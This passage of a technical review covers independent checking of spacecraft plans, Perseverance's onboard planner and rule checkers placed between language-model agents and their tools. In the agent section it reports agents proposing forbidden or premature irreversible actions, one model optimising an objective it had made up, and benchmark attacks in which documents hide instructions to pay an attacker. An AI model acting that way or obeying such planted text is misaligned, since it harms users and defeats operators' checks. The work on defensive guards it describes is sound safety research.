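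*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the programs in the experiment failed on average on only about 7 in 10,000 inputs, a lower rate than any the critics had published. The students had already tested their programs themselves before the 200 tests, which were only a condition for entering the experiment. The critics had not tested statistically whether failures in their own experiments were independent. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs did, and it also found that the failures were not independent. Its development method was close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

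Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow statistical question, but they did not conclude that using several versions is useless. In their data, groups of three programs failed on about 4 in 100,000 inputs, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. They also stress that they studied one small problem and that the result may not extend to others.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains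 them. Programs in different languages, and from different agents, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

None of these experiments paired a planner with a rule checker. Such a pair may well share fewer coding errors than two versions of the same program, because only the planner has to search for a plan. But the people who write the planner and the checker all have to interpret the flight rules, and they can easily misread a rule in the same way. For instance, they might all forget to count calibrations as part of the time Hyperion is switched on. The rules in EO-1's safety monitor came from the same reviews as the planner's model, even though the monitor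 was written separately.

### How much a second check is worth

No mission has published the numbers needed to calculate the benefit, but an invented example shows what matters most. Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans is unsafe and a checker misses 10 percent of those. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the planner's errors, the share of unsafe plans that get through is

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

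Now suppose half of the unsafe plans come from an error that the planner and the checker share. The checker misses all of these, and still misses 10 percent of the others:

0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.00055, or 5.5 in 10,000

The check now removes less than half of the unsafe plans, although the checker is as good as before at finding errors it does not share. Improving it further hardly helps. Even if it missed only 1 percent of the unsafe plans not caused by shared errors, about 5 unsafe plans in every 10,000 plans would still get through. If shared errors caused a tenth of the unsafe plans instead of half, the original checker would let through only 1.9 in 10,000.

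The calculation should also include false alarms. If the checker that shares half of the planner's errors also rejects 1 percent of safe plans, it stops about 100 safe plans and 4.5 unsafe ones out of every 10,000 plans. That may be worthwhile if a rejected plan means losing one image and an unsafe plan could destroy the spacecraft, but not if the rule protects only image quality.

A team that wants a second check should therefore design it to work differently from the first. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance. For Hyperion, a check on the detector's temperature would be more useful than a second count of minutes, because it could still work if the 19-minute limit itself were wrong.

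Even then, a team cannot assume that the remaining errors are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

### What people add

A rule checker can report only violations of the rules it contains, while a reviewer can also ask whether the plan serves the mission's goals. If scientists meant to photograph one volcano and someone entered the coordinates of another, the plan may still obey every rule. Howey and colleagues point out that some goals are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change, and that no planning language can express them. A person who knows these goals can still judge a plan by them.

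People can also object to an action because it is unfamiliar, before any rule forbids it. The Deep Space 1 project objected to how Remote Agent switched off the spacecraft's camera, but the team that had long used the plan for testing did not. This suggests that a reviewer from outside the planning team may be more useful than another member of it.

There is much less evidence on how reliably human reviewers catch errors. Smith et al. and Cichy et al. describe what reviewers contributed, but neither paper measures how many errors they missed. Accounts of successful reviews are a poor substitute for that measurement, because a missed error is recorded only if it later causes a visible problem. The command errors on Mars Global Surveyor and other missions show that review can fail, but not how often.

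Human reviewers may not catch a planner's mistakes. Cesta and colleagues write that even engineers and scientists have difficulty checking planning models and their solutions by simple inspection. Reviewers may also share the modeller's mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, and Knight and Leveson suspect that people who design tests tend to make the same errors as programmers. Reviewers also get little practice at spotting unsafe plans when the planner is good. If 1 in 1,000 plans is unsafe, someone who reads one plan a day will see an unsafe one about every three years, and may well have stopped reading carefully by then.

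A mission could measure its reviewers' reliability by planting known errors in plans and counting how many they find. Smith and colleagues propose this kind of test for comparing automated test methods, and it would work for people too. Mistaken intentions and unfamiliar hazards are harder to plant than broken rules because someone has to think of them first, but a test without them would omit the errors for which human review matters most.

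## What Perseverance's onboard planner took over from ground checking

After Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, operators on Earth decided when each of its activities would start. Since 5 October 2023, a planner on the rover has chosen the start times, within limits the operators set. Because the mission has run the same rover both ways, it is fairly easy to see which checks moved onboard and which stayed on the ground.

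### From a master sequence to a plan file

Before the change, the rover followed a master sequence, which woke its computer, started each activity's own command sequence at a fixed time and later shut the computer down. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the computer wakes at 11:42:03, the mast instruments start observing at 11:54:30 and the drive starts at 13:12:34. A clean-up sequence at 15:10:21 stops the drive if it is still going, and the rover photographs its new surroundings from 15:19:50.

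A plan file for the same day contains limits instead of these exact times. The mast observations have a time range of 11:30 to 13:30 and an expected duration of 53 minutes, and they need a warm mast and camera. The drive must start after the observations, needs warm motors and must not overlap a radio pass to an orbiter. The photographs must start after the drive. Each activity also has a priority, an expected power demand and a list of the resources it occupies.

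The master sequence could not represent constraints of this kind, so operators had to choose fixed times that satisfied them and check the result before uplink. A table by Hazelrig and colleagues lists constraints as "honored via ground checks" under the master sequence and "honored onboard" with the planner. The fixed times also wasted resources. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the earlier rover Curiosity, in which activities used on average 28 percent less than operators had budgeted for them.

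### How the planner builds a schedule

The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the permitted time range and removes every start time that a dependency, the power supply, the battery or an occupied resource rules out. It places the activity at one of the remaining times, then moves on to the next activity. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes each choice without looking ahead, and it never changes an earlier placement.

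In an invented example, activity A has a higher priority than activity B, takes 30 minutes and can start at any time from 12:00 to 14:00. Activity B takes an hour, must start by 12:15 and cannot overlap with A. The scheduler places A at 12:00, which leaves no valid start time for B, so it drops B. Both would have fitted if A had started at 13:15. Operators can prevent this by giving B the higher priority or by requiring A to follow B.

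The greedy method can therefore leave out an activity, but it does not place one where a modelled constraint forbids it. Remote Agent's pruned search had the same property. The greedy method is also fast. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports an average of six seconds per schedule, on a processor that the planner shares with about 90 other tasks. CASPER needed minutes on EO-1.

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks the rover's state about once a second. If a drive ends at 13:40 instead of 14:00, the controller can start the photographs early, as long as their time range and other constraints allow it. If the drive runs late, the controller delays the photographs. If the delay grows too long, it vetoes them, and the scheduler looks for another time that day.

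Larger deviations, such as a failed activity or one that ends much earlier or later than expected, trigger a new schedule. While the scheduler runs, it cannot place new activities in the next short period, because their start times could pass before it finishes. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per Martian day in flight, averaging about 16.

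### Dependencies, heating and sleep

One activity can depend on how another ended. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with five activities, A to E, modelled on how the rover's driving team structures its work. C required A to succeed and B to finish. D required only that C had either finished or not been scheduled, and E required the same of D. When the tester made A fail, the planner dropped C and still ran D and E. If D had required C to finish, and E had required D to finish, A's failure would have cancelled D and E as well.

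An operator who reads a dependency as plain English can predict the wrong schedule. The flight software must treat any condition on an unknown activity as false, even a negative one. Suppose B may run only if activity X has not been scheduled. If X appears in neither the current plan nor the last two, it is unknown, so B does not run even though its condition seems to be satisfied. This convention is cautious because a mistyped activity number blocks an activity instead of releasing it.

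Heating was the hardest part of the planner to build. Motors and instruments must be warm before use, and warm-up time depends on the hour, the weather and whether a neighbouring activity has already warmed the same part. To simplify the calculation, the scheduler treats the temperature as constant within 10-minute intervals (Gaines gives 15 as an example). The controller compares predicted temperatures with measured ones, and can start heating later on a warm day or extend it on a cold one. Chien adds that the old, conservative predictions often left SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, warmer than ideal for its measurements.

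The planner also decides when the rover sleeps. Being awake drains the battery faster than the rover's generator can charge it, so the rover sleeps between activities. On Martian days 942 and 947 of the mission, attempts to collect a rock sample failed. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that the planner shut the rover down after each failure, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could try again the next day instead of spending a day recharging.

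Some hardware does not fit this scheme. One heater, on the small arm that handles samples, puts extra mechanical load on the arm when it switches on or off. To protect the arm and its force measurements, the team has to keep the rover awake across several activities, although the planner would normally let it sleep between them.

### Where the planner's authority ends

The planner chooses when the rover does each activity and leaves out any that do not fit, but it does not otherwise choose what the rover does.

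| Decision | With the master sequence | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities to request | People | People |
| Commands inside each activity | People | People |
| Communication windows | People | People |
| Permitted times, order and resource limits | People, who also check them | People set them, the planner enforces them |
| Actual start times | People | Planner |
| Heating, sleep and waking | People | Planner |

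The planner runs an activity by starting a command sequence that people have written, as the master sequence did. The planner has the sequence's number, expected duration and power demand, but no description of the individual commands. It therefore cannot enforce a flight rule such as "do not send command X with arguments Y", or a rule on the spacing of two commands in the same sequence. Connell and colleagues report that writing sequences is mostly unchanged, apart from some logic that had relied on exact times.

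The flight software restricts the planner further. The planner can read the list of communication windows but cannot change it. Its sleep and wake requests go to the same program that handles those commands from the ground, and the same checks prevent the rover from sleeping through a communication window. At a lower level, the software checks for conflicts between activities and monitors power, temperature and battery charge for faults. According to Gaines, these protections already guarded the rover against human command errors, and the team added more monitors for battery charge and plan errors.

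The limit on battery charge appears at several of these levels. Waldram notes that operators are not allowed to plan for the charge to fall below 40 percent. The planner has its own minimum, a drive's command sequence can stop the drive if the charge gets too low, and fault protection also monitors the battery. These checks use different information, so they are less likely to share an error, but they can give conflicting results. In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues wrote that the mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them.

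### Checking a plan that will change

Before uplink, the ground team runs two programs that simulate the rover. The first, Copilot, uses the same scheduling algorithms as the onboard planner. It predicts a schedule from the operators' activities and constraints and generates the plan file. If an activity does not fit, a related tool shows the scheduler's steps and the reason, so that operators can change a time range or a priority.

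The second program, SSim, is a simulation built from modules of the flight software. It starts from the rover's latest telemetry, validates the plan file, generates a schedule, and simulates execution and any rescheduling. People then review outputs that look like the rover's. The simulation differs from flight in that it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge. Activities also do not take exactly as long as they do on Mars, so the simulation reschedules at different times.

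Copilot and SSim both use the planner's scheduling algorithm or the code itself, so neither is an independent check of the planner. An error in the algorithm would probably appear in them too. They can reveal a mistake in the day's inputs, such as a time range that is too short or a sequence that the plan file names but nobody has sent to the rover. These are probably the operators' most frequent mistakes, since the inputs change every day and the planner's code rarely does.

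Hazelrig and colleagues write that the team's original idea was to simulate "the multiverse" of possible outcomes for each plan file and change the plan to prevent the bad ones. They describe a refined approach in which the team simulates the most likely outcome, fixes any real problems and sends the plan.

They argue that the plan's restrictions leave few outcomes that differ in important ways. Dependencies fix most of the order, resource claims prevent unwanted overlaps, and scientists' time ranges limit how far an activity can move. The team also does not write plans with alternative endings, so the rover will not drill on a day when it was supposed to drive. The argument also relies on the flight software's conflict checks and fault responses. A planning shift of about six hours would leave little time for the original approach anyway.

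This reasoning is sound as long as the constraints in the plan file are right. Suppose two activities must not overlap, but someone forgot to mark the resource they share. In a simulation of the likely outcome, the first ends 40 minutes before the second starts, so the error doesn't show. On Mars, the first starts late because a motor is cold, and the planner lets the two overlap. The flight software's own conflict checks would then have to catch the overlap. Simulating many outcomes might have exposed the missing constraint before the plan was sent. Waldram lists wrongly encoded parallelism in the ground model among the causes of the mission's anomalies.

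The team did not regard the planner as a substitute for this simulation. The team's criteria for going back to the master sequence included any problem with SSim that left "an open vulnerability in command validation".

### How many flight rules have automated checks

Around the time of landing, software checked about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules, or 7.5 percent. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the process as "heavily manual", with each team maintaining its own rules and some rules hastily written. The planner took control more than two years later, so the figure doesn't show what the planner changed, but it suggests that few of the rules existed in a form a planner could have used.

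JPL has since built better tools, such as *Tower*, which Perseverance and Curiosity both use. *Tower* combines results from several checkers, including SSim, and marks each rule as passed, flagged or violated. Its report lists every rule in the mission's dictionary, whether or not the software could check it. If a programming error crashes a check, the rule stays on the list and a person has to deal with it. JPL says FRESH, the simpler checker that reduces thousands of rules to a few dozen, exists only as a prototype for Perseverance.

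The published descriptions of Tower and the planner give no newer count of automated rules and no count of the flight rules in the planner itself. The planner's design would make the second count hard to define. CASPER had a model of its satellite on board, whereas Perseverance's planner has general mechanisms, such as time ranges, dependencies, resource claims, heating requirements and limits on power and charge, and takes most of the particular values from the plan file. One resource claim on the robotic arm can cover many written rules about what must not happen while the arm moves, and a rule about a single command may have no counterpart in the planner.

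The ground software adds many of these constraints automatically. For example, it keeps incompatible activities out of radio passes and protects against known quirks of the onboard scheduler. The activity dictionary describes what each activity needs and what it may run alongside, and the developers had to translate it into a limited number of yes-or-no resource markers in the plan file. Whether the planner follows many of the rules therefore depends on this translation.

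Keeping the constraints on the ground makes them easier to change, since a corrected rule can go up with the next plan and needs no new flight software. Corrections can still take time. In one case, the mission again allowed a camera on the mast to work during radio passes, but the automatic constraints would not reflect this for another one or two months, so operators overrode them by hand in the meantime.

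### What the test campaign covered

The team did most of its testing in 2022, after more than a year of ordinary operations on Mars. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests, called verification activities, covered 154 requirements for the planner's first release. Reich and Chien later reported 35 verification activities with 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items that passed. The two reports probably used different methods to count requirements, and the later one may include work for the second release.

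EO-1's team had tested mainly by varying whole scenarios at random. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex than a satellite and its activities and surroundings are less predictable. Most of the rover's tests instead targeted one capability at a time, such as heating, dependencies or the handover from one plan to the next. The test about unknown activities was one of these.

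The team also converted real plans from about 500 Martian days into plan files and ran them with the planner in control. It dropped its planned formal tests with random variations because it now had real plans and real data on temperatures and durations. Reich and Chien write that random testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real plans are a good guide to ordinary days, but operators had written these for a master sequence with fixed times and generous margins, so they may rarely have come close to the situations that only a flexible planner creates.

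Testing revealed 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating control. For each anomaly, the team either fixed the flight software and repeated the test or adopted a workaround, such as a new flight rule for operators. Parjan and Gaines do not say how many anomalies led to a new rule.

A new rule of this kind moves work from the software back to people. If the planner mishandles a rare combination of activities and the team leaves the code alone, someone has to keep that combination out of every future plan. This can be the better choice, because a late change to flight software needs testing and can introduce new errors, and the forbidden combination may be one that nobody wants. But the rule book then needs entries for the planner itself, and ground review has to enforce them, so a planner built to follow constraints on board can add to the constraints that people check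 on the ground. Where the ground software can add the restriction automatically, operators have little extra work.

### From two rejections to daily use

JPL had considered onboard schedulers for two earlier rover missions. Operators of Spirit and Opportunity were already using MAPGEN to plan on the ground when engineers proposed, in 2007, running the CASPER scheduler on the rovers along with AEGIS, a program that chooses targets for the instruments. The mission approved AEGIS but rejected CASPER. Curiosity's designers evaluated an onboard scheduler early on and left it out. Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons for either decision. JPL had a stronger reason to use one on Perseverance, because that rover was required to do more work per Martian day than Curiosity.

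The planner arrived late. Development began in 2016, stopped in April 2020, before launch, and resumed in May 2022. Because of the delay, the team had a working rover and a fallback that operators trusted by the time the planner arrived.

Tests on Mars began in May 2023, when the planner spent about 30 minutes controlling dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. The second test added communication windows, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering activities for a whole Martian day. In August, the operations team rehearsed full planning shifts and executed the plans on the rover's twin on Earth. More than 150 people took the training course, and for about the first six months a planner specialist sat with each shift.

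The team later lifted the strict ordering of the first phase, and all the features operators wanted were available by May 2024. Other features in the flight software remain switched off, including preferred start times and the more complex kinds of dependency, because the team judged that their benefits did not justify the work of testing and supporting them. Leaving them off also gives operators fewer behaviours to anticipate.

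By December 2025, the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days and 12,000 requested activities, according to Chien's 2026 summary. It revised its schedule 16 times a day on average. During that time the rover drove more than 20 kilometres and collected more than 10 rock cores, though it would have done much of this with master sequences too. Gaines gives a clearer measure of the planner's benefit, attributing nearly 800 metres of extra driving to it in the first year, with up to 75 metres gained in a single drive.

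Gaines also counts five flight anomalies in that year that involved flaws in the planner's own software. In two of them, the mission lost an activity and its science, but neither endangered the rover. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly for reasons other than the flaw. In the other, it rejected a whole plan file that had reached the rover by an unusual route.

Hazelrig and colleagues put the average ground planning time for a one-day plan at just under six hours in March 2025. That is about an hour less than when the onboard planner took over, but more than the five hours the mission had aimed for. Better tools and more practice may account for some of the reduction, and no published figure isolates the time spent checking flight rules.

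The team goes back to a master sequence during safe mode, flight software updates, and solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact for a few weeks.

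## Hard-coded action rules for language-model agents

Remote Agent, CASPER and Perseverance's planner could schedule only activities that engineers had described beforehand. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, usually by calling tools such as a payment service, a file system or a robot arm, and it is not limited to activities described in advance. The model can propose an action that its instructions forbid, so developers put separate code between the model and its tools to accept, reject or repair each proposal.

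### Searching within the rules or checking afterwards

A constraint planner applies its rules while searching for a valid plan, so CASPER could add a downlink when EO-1's recorder had no room for an image. A rule checker can only block the recording, which leaves the agent to plan the downlink. The checker works much like the ground software that tests a finished command sequence, but it runs before every action, usually without a person to read the result.

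A rejection is more useful if the agent can recover from it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a solver checks each proposed tool call against rules about the order of calls. If a call breaks a rule, the model generates another, until one complies or the attempts run out. *Sapien* (2026) tells the agent which part of the call failed which condition, so the agent doesn't have to guess what to change.

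A checker that examines one action at a time can also approve a first step that leaves no permitted way to finish. In *Soteria* (2026), the language model writes a whole plan, including its branches, before it acts. Software then verifies that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path complies with the policy. An accepted plan satisfies the encoded rules, as a finished CASPER plan did, but the model may never write a plan that passes.

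### A rule checker before each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for such rules. When the agent proposes an action, the checker finds the rules that this type of action triggers and evaluates their conditions. If the conditions hold, it applies the rule's response, which can be to ask the user, stop the agent, run a fixed action or have a language model reconsider. This is a complete rule:

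```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A transfer to the user's son Bob goes ahead, while a transfer to a new colleague called Bob waits for the user's approval. The hard part is `is_to_family_member`, a separate piece of code that needs a reliable list of relatives and their accounts. As with Remote Agent's rules for legal turns, someone who reads only the rule cannot check this code.

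In tests, AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, adding milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the robot rules, they caught only 71 percent of the hazardous actions, though about 96 percent of the actions they flagged were hazardous.

The harm a rule prevents has to be weighed against the useful work it blocks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured both for rules that their software compiles from written policies. One of their banking rules amounts to this:

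pay(r) → named_by_user(r) ∨ in_history(r)

The agent may pay a recipient only if the user has named them or they already appear in the account's transactions. The checker takes its facts from the user's messages and from tool results, never from the model's own statements. In the banking test, which is part of a benchmark called AgentDojo, the documents that the agent reads contain hidden instructions to pay an attacker. The other two tests simulate customer service for an airline and a retailer.

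| Measure | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail: state-changing calls that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking: ordinary tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

With the rules, the airline agent made only a third as many state-changing calls, so it broke fewer rules partly because it acted less. It still completed tasks more reliably over repeated attempts. The banking agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, but there were only 16, so the difference could be due to chance. One clear cause is that when the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number may appear only in the bill. The rule then blocks the payment, as it would an attacker's, because the user never named the recipient. The rule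 also did not stop the agent from diverting money to someone already in the transaction history, which happened in 8 of 288 attacked runs.

The compiled rules contained errors familiar to spacecraft engineers. The language model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. EO-1's executive had the same kind of fault in its check on the transceiver. Yu and colleagues found most such errors with simple automatic checks, which repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones. They also replayed the rules over records of earlier conversations, much as EO-1's team compared CASPER's sequences with past ones. During development, this replay exposed a rule that would have blocked 96 percent of one tool's calls in runs that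 had completed their tasks.

Another way to find errors is to compare two encodings of the same policy. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for a series of actions that passes a set of generated checks but violates a separate model of the procedures, or the reverse. Each such series shows where the two encodings disagree, so that someone can resolve the difference, but this method can't detect a misreading that both encodings share.

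Some developers let a second language model judge each call instead. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives this model the full written policy and a checklist to treat only as a guide. The model can interpret a clause that nobody has managed to encode, but engineers cannot test its judgement once and then rely on it, as they could with a fixed rule. Simulated conversations also took 74 percent longer in a reimplementation by Yu and colleagues, whose own checker needed microseconds per decision.

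### A language model that writes the problem for a solver

A language model can also translate the request into a formal problem and leave the planning to a solver, which looks for a plan that obeys the rules, as CASPER did. On EO-1, for example, the language model would list the requested images, and engineers would write the Hyperion imager's 19-minute limit in a part of the problem that the model could not change. If the language model also wrote the limit, the solver would enforce any mistake in it.

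Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, apply this design to a spacecraft that inspects another in orbit. It works in four steps:

1. The language model turns the operator's command into a partial specification and leaves blank whatever the command does not state.
2. A planner chooses manoeuvres and durations from a graph of permitted behaviours, without changing anything the operator specified.
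3. Another component proposes the points that the spacecraft should pass through.
4. An optimiser computes a trajectory that stays outside a safety zone around the target, even if the spacecraft loses control and drifts for an orbit.

One command is to drift towards the target, stay near it for one orbit and withdraw, all within five orbits. The language model fills in the three manoeuvres, the one-orbit stay and the five-orbit limit. The planner then allots 2.5 orbits to the approach and 1.5 to the withdrawal.

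The large model GPT-5.6 Terra produced exactly the right specification for 98 of 100 commands in each of three test sets. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 75 right on one of those sets. Its score rose to 88 when a verifier pointed out inconsistencies and the model could revise its answer twice, but further revisions did not help. Most of the remaining errors were specifications with a valid structure but the wrong meaning, which the verifier could not detect.

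If the language model omits the five-orbit limit, the planner may choose a seven-orbit trajectory that is safe and physically possible, and every later check will pass. Takubo and colleagues measured this kind of error in a system with a conventional, rule-based parser. Given 100 commands in the style of terse radio calls, the system produced 85 finished trajectories, but only 60 matched what the operator meant. The other 25 satisfied the safety constraints but did not do what the operator wanted. An operator could catch many such errors by reading the partial specification, which is much shorter than a command sequence, before the planner starts.

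A verifier can also pass a plan that achieves almost nothing. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on 35 space planning problems, such as scheduling observations and designing satellite constellations. The agents wrote their own planning programs, and a separate verifier recalculated timing, geometry and resource use from the submitted plans. Two systems, using GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, produced valid plans for all 35, while the weakest did so for 23. On some types of problem, the best agents scored higher than specialised solvers.

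But Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.25 points on stereo imaging, where the best solvers averaged 96. Its observations were individually valid but often did not form the overlapping pairs that a stereo image requires. Another system, using Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes optimised an objective it had made up for these problems. The researchers note that part of the documentation was ambiguous, so not every stereo failure was the agent's fault. The tests used models from earlier in 2026. Newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but checking only for feasibility would still not reveal them.

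### A learned policy with a shield

In some systems, a neural network trained by trial and error, rather than a language model, chooses the actions. The network's policy, its learned way of choosing, contains no explicit rules. A shield is code that checks each action the network chooses and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested shields on a simulated imaging satellite. At each decision, the network could charge the battery, send data to the ground, slow the reaction wheels or photograph one of the next 32 targets. The satellite failed if its battery ran out or a wheel spun too fast. The shield checked for both dangers every 60 seconds, even in the middle of an activity.

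Three of the four shields used a simplified model of the satellite to estimate which actions would keep it safe. The fourth used handwritten rules. It estimated the energy the satellite would need in the Earth's shadow, added a reserve, and subtracted what the solar panels would supply before then. If the battery held less than that amount, the shield forced the satellite to charge.

The researchers trained the network on runs of three orbits and tested it on runs of 90. About half of the satellites survived without a shield, and at least 99.6 percent survived with any of the shields. The handwritten shield changed 1.5 percent of the network's actions, and the other three changed about 6 percent. Since survival was nearly the same, many of the extra interventions were probably unnecessary. A few satellites failed even under shields derived from the safety model, because the model's guarantees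 apply to a simplified satellite, not to the detailed simulation.

A shield can also protect a satellite whose policy is unsafe. One network, trained in a simulation without these dangers, never chose to charge. Without a shield, the satellite survived 2.4 orbits on average. With shields, which changed between 27 and 38 percent of the network's actions, it nearly always lasted all 90. When targets were numerous, however, the shielded network collected fewer valuable images than the safety-trained networks, because the shield sometimes forced the satellite to charge while passing over the best targets.

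### Reversible and irreversible actions at a lunar base

A checker can apply stricter rules to actions that cannot be undone. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, test this idea on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only spare is faulty. Other units contain working modules, but removing one from a live unit permanently damages its connector, so a flight rule requires approval from Earth. The reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon be below the horizon.

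The researchers compared three rules for when the rover may carry out an action that the language model proposes:

| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Every precondition verified | Every precondition verified |
| Optimistic | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false |
| Mixed | No precondition known to be false, with one guess allowed per fact | Every precondition verified |

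The executor, which runs the approved actions, records each fact as true, false or undecided. After the start, only measurements can change this record, not the base's inventory or the language model's output. When the model proposes an irreversible action with an undecided precondition, the mixed rule makes the executor find the set of measurements that can settle the precondition in time with the fewest resources. Approval from Earth counts as another precondition, and requesting it is the only measurement that can settle it. If no reply could arrive before Earth drops below the horizon, the rover stops.

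Huang and colleagues prove that if the measurements are correct, the mixed rule never allows an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the language model outputs. The executor starts with true facts and updates them only from correct measurements, so its facts stay true and any precondition it has verified must hold. The proof covers only preconditions that engineers have listed. A forgotten precondition goes unchecked, like a flight rule missing from CASPER's model.

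The researchers tested the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on sixteen missions and compared it with two systems similar to those that have flown. One ran handwritten procedures in PLEXIL, a language for executing plans, and the other planned with EUROPA and executed through PLEXIL. The table counts successful runs. Results in brackets are for procedures that engineers revised after learning about each problem.

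| Missions | Language model with mixed rule | PLEXIL | EUROPA and PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 routine repairs and deliveries | 19 of 21 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 6 with an unforeseen problem | 17 of 18 | 0 of 6 (4 of 6) | 0 of 6 (6 of 6) |
| 1 with two faults in a row | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 with wrong inventory records | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The language model was most useful for unforeseen problems. It had no clear advantage in missions where the inventory listed the wrong location for the particular module the rover had to deliver. Engineers had foreseen this kind of error and given the conventional systems a fixed procedure for searching by serial number, which was enough.

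The researchers also tested wrong records in thousands of simpler simulations, with a search program in place of the language model. Even when every record was false, the mixed rule led to no hazardous action. A false entry usually caused one failed attempt, and the median number of planning rounds rose from four to eight. Under the cautious rule, the rover had to check locations before acting on them, and its median sensing time rose from 12.5 to 28.8 seconds. Under the mixed rule, it stayed at 3.4 seconds.

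The optimistic rule led to hazardous actions in 7.9 percent of trials with correct records and 4.5 percent with entirely false ones. Of its 2,033 hazardous trials across the main simulations, only 12 resulted from a false record. In most of the others, nothing had established whether the precondition held. More accurate records would therefore have done little to make the rule safe.

In the detailed simulations, the language model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times in 58 runs under the mixed rule, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor held back all 23. Under the optimistic rule, all 21 such actions went ahead and eight were hazardous. Six of these were handovers onto an occupied stand that left the cargo on the ground, where the rover could not retrieve it.

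The language model was still slow under the mixed rule. Its successful routine deliveries took a median of 1,201 seconds, compared with 464 and 471 for the conventional systems. These times exclude planning calls to the model, because the researchers stopped the mission clock while it computed. Those calls took another 744 seconds in the median run.

The safety result also depends on accurate sensors. About 0.7 percent of the rover's sensed values were wrong, and the simpler simulations had no hazardous actions under the mixed rule at error rates up to 2 percent. At 5 percent, two trials in 1,000 contained a hazardous action.

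### Claude's routes for Perseverance

Anthropic's language model Claude helped to plan two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. According to NASA, Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Before sending the drive commands, engineers on the ground ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

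Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for earlier rovers, and revised its own waypoints. JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. They divided one part of the route more finely because ground-level images, which Claude had not received, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor.

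That correction was prompted by extra information about the terrain, not by a rule violation. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. But the demonstration kept both the simulation and the human review, so it provides little evidence on whether coded rules could replace them.

### How far the spacecraft precedent carries

Explicit rules transfer most directly from the spacecraft precedent to language-model agents. An operator can read a limit on payments as easily as a limit on an instrument's time, and a program can enforce it whatever the model's reasons for proposing the payment. Such rules greatly reduced harmful actions in both the tests of compiled rules and the lunar simulations, without the model being retrained.

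Layered checks also carry over to language-model agents. EO-1's executive once closed instrument covers before a turn when the CASPER planner had wrongly left them open. Similarly, a payment service could enforce its own limits even if an agent's checker failed. But the layers need different sources of information, because one mistaken entry in a shared source could make them all fail.

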